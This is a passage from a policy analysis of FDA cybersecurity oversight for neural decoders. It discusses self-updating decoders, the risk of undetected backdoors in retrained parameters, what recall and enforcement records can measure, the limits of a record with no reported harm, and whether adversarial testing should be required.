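A plan is easiest to apply when a company retrains one decoder at its offices, tests it and sends the new version to every user. It is harder to apply to a decoder that recalibrates itself. CORP updated participant T5's handwriting decoder after every sentence, possibly producing as many as 870 versions over his 15 sessions. Nobody could review each version individually, and one that suited T5 would be useless to someone else.

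The FDA could approve only the procedure that produces the versions. A meaningful plan for a decoder like CORP would need to specify safeguards such as user confirmation, limits on change and a way to undo bad updates. It is uncertain how the agency would judge such a plan for a decoder that changes differently in every patient. A plan could also pass every accuracy test without addressing attacks, if all the tests used genuine signals.

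The cybersecurity guidance widens this gap. For changes that need a new application, the FDA distinguishes those that may affect security, such as new encryption or a new wireless connection, from those that probably do not. It puts "a change to an algorithm" in the second group, provided the software's structure and connections stay the same. Manufacturers need to supply much less security documentation for changes in that group.

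This is reasonable for a conventional formula, but a retrained decoder can contain a backdoor in its learned parameters while its structure and connections stay the same. The updated software bill of materials would not reveal the backdoor either, because it lists software components and not the recordings that trained the decoder. The FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, so a reviewer could still ask about the training data, although the classification gives the reviewer less reason to do so.

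Restoring a saved version of a decoder is a good way to undo a bad update, but the FDA advises manufacturers to block returns to older software unless safety requires them, because attackers can exploit old flaws. A manufacturer can meet both aims by storing the decoder's learned parameters separately from its firmware, or by digitally signing each permitted return. The agency suggests signing for software. A company would have to design signing in from the start, since a patient whose decoder has just failed cannot wait for it to be added.

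### What the record can count

The FDA's record contains several kinds of event, and each measures something different.

| Record | What a count would show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety communications and recalls | Flaws that someone found and made public | Flaws nobody has found or reported |
| Held or refused applications | Products the FDA stopped, at least for a time | Weaknesses the reviewers did not ask about |
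| False Claims Act cases | Alleged false statements to the government about security | Insecure products that involved no such statement |
| Injuries traced to an attack | Harm that an investigator could explain | Attacks that looked like ordinary faults |

Even the first row is hard to total. The Abbott recall covered about 465,000 pacemakers, while a single warning about the Contec monitor covered products that several companies sold under their own names. The FDA also mentions URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, two sets of flaws in widely used components that raised safety concerns for many types of device. Counting announcements would treat each of these as one event, and counting devices would let the Abbott recall dominate the total. A rise in either number could mean that devices had become less secure or that more researchers were looking for flaws.

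These cases show that the agency acts before anyone is known to have been injured, which counts in its favor. They involved radio links, firmware and network connections, the parts of a device that the guidance covers best. None involved a decoder that misread brain activity.

The number of refused applications would be a better measure of whether section 524B has changed anything. The FDA explains when it will put an application on hold, but gives no number of holds or refusals. Morgan Lewis interprets the law as allowing the agency to refuse permission on cybersecurity grounds alone. That power may also influence companies that never risk a refusal, and a count of refusals would not measure this effect.

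The False Claims Act lets the US government recover money from companies that make false claims for payment, and a whistleblower can start a case. The clearest security example is a settlement with Illumina, which makes DNA sequencers. Morgan Lewis reports that a whistleblower accused the company of ignoring vulnerabilities and misrepresenting its products in federal grants and contracts. The complaint and settlement relied on the FDA's older quality rules and did not refer to the new cybersecurity duties.

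That makes the case weak evidence about section 524B. It concerned statements to the government rather than an injured patient, and because it settled, the allegations were not proven in court. But it shows that poor security can cost a manufacturer money even when no attack has occurred. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is continuing its program against cybersecurity fraud. The new law could make such cases easier to bring, because companies now have explicit duties and can falsely claim to have met them.

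Better figures may already exist. The FDA recommends that manufacturers record what share of known vulnerabilities they have patched, how long each patch took, and how long it then took to reach devices in use. Companies would report these figures to the agency in applications and, for some high-risk devices, in annual reports. If the FDA published them, even as averages for each type of device, they would show more about patients' exposure than a list of recalls does.

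### Why an absence of reported harm proves little

No patient is known to have suffered harm from an attack on a neural decoder. For implanted decoders, the small number of users is enough to make this weak evidence. Suppose 100 people use one for a year and none has a harmful attack. By the same rule used for the Abbott pacemakers, this makes an annual rate above about 3 percent unlikely:

3 / 100 = 0.03

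That would still be an alarming rate for a medical device. And the calculation assumes that someone would recognize every attack. If investigators recognized only one in ten, the limit would rise to about 30 percent:

3 / (100 × 0.1) = 0.3

The true rate could be zero, but a clean record from so few people is also consistent with a rate that would worry any doctor.

The FDA says it is "not possible to assess and quantify the likelihood" of a cybersecurity exploit from historical data, and instead asks manufacturers to judge how easily someone could exploit a flaw. Past failures help predict when parts will wear out, because parts wear out at fairly steady rates, but they are a poor guide to what a deliberate attacker will do. The FDA also warns that exploiting a flaw usually becomes easier over a device's lifetime, so several years without an incident should not reassure a company that has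 left a flaw unrepaired.

Better records would help, and FDA recommends in its guidance that devices log security events, such as changed settings, login attempts and unusual network traffic, and preserve evidence for investigators. An attack through the electrodes or the screen might not produce any of these events. In that case, the log would show an authorized user and a normal connection, even though the decoder output the wrong letter.

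Investigating that letter would require the recording that the decoder received, the version of the decoder at that moment and its scores for the other letters. If the decoder updates itself, the version matters as much as the recording, because the same signal could produce a different letter an hour later. Storing all this creates a risk, because brain recordings are sensitive and valuable to steal. A short rolling record that the user can save after an error would limit that risk, but it would miss attacks that nobody noticed at the time.

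### Flexible guidance or required tests

One argument for flexible guidance is that devices need different amounts of security. The FDA expects far more security work for a thermometer that helps control a treatment than for a simple one that connects to nothing. Threats also change faster than regulations. The agency has revised its premarket guidance twice since 2023, while a binding rule normally takes much longer to amend.

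Hogan Lovells warns that the existing requirements could strain small companies and discourage innovation. The firm represents manufacturers, so it has reason to stress the burden, but the concern is realistic for decoders, which small companies and university laboratories often develop. Keeping a useful decoder off the market would also harm people who need it to speak.

A fixed test for decoders also has technical problems. If the FDA required every company to report accuracy under one standard attack, companies would build decoders that resist that attack. The history of image recognition suggests that many of those defenses would fail against an attacker who knew about them. A pass mark can also certify the wrong property, as the EEGNet certificate did. No single perturbation size suits both scalp recordings and spike counts.

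The argument for required tests is that flexible guidance lets a manufacturer avoid testing whether its decoder can withstand attack. Under the present guidance, one company might hire experts to attack its decoder while another tests only the radio link, and both could describe their security testing as complete. Patients and doctors would have no way to compare the two. Clear requirements might also reduce costs for companies that now learn what the FDA expects halfway through a review.

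The FDA is specific on other subjects. It names cryptographic standards, warns against particular error checks that offer no protection from an attacker, and recommends detailed bench tests for an implant's wires. But it has no settled test to name for decoders. No standard attack exists for intracortical decoders because nobody appears to have published any attack on them.

Requiring manufacturers to report their testing would avoid most of the problems of a fixed test. For penetration tests, the FDA already asks who the testers were, how independent they were, what they examined, how long they spent, which methods they used and what they found. The same format would work for a decoder, with the manufacturer also reporting how much the testers knew about the decoder and its defenses, how large a change they could make, and how the attacks affected accuracy and false alarms. For a decoder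 that keeps learning, the testers would also need to attack it while it updates and check whether the damage remains after they stop.

This requirement would let testers choose the attack and would not impose one pass mark on every device, but someone would have to attempt an attack. Congress has given the FDA the authority to add it by regulation. For a decoder that controls a wheelchair or provides a person's only means of communication, the evidence from EEG is strong enough to justify the cost of testing. For low-risk uses, a written explanation of why the manufacturer did not run the test could be enough.
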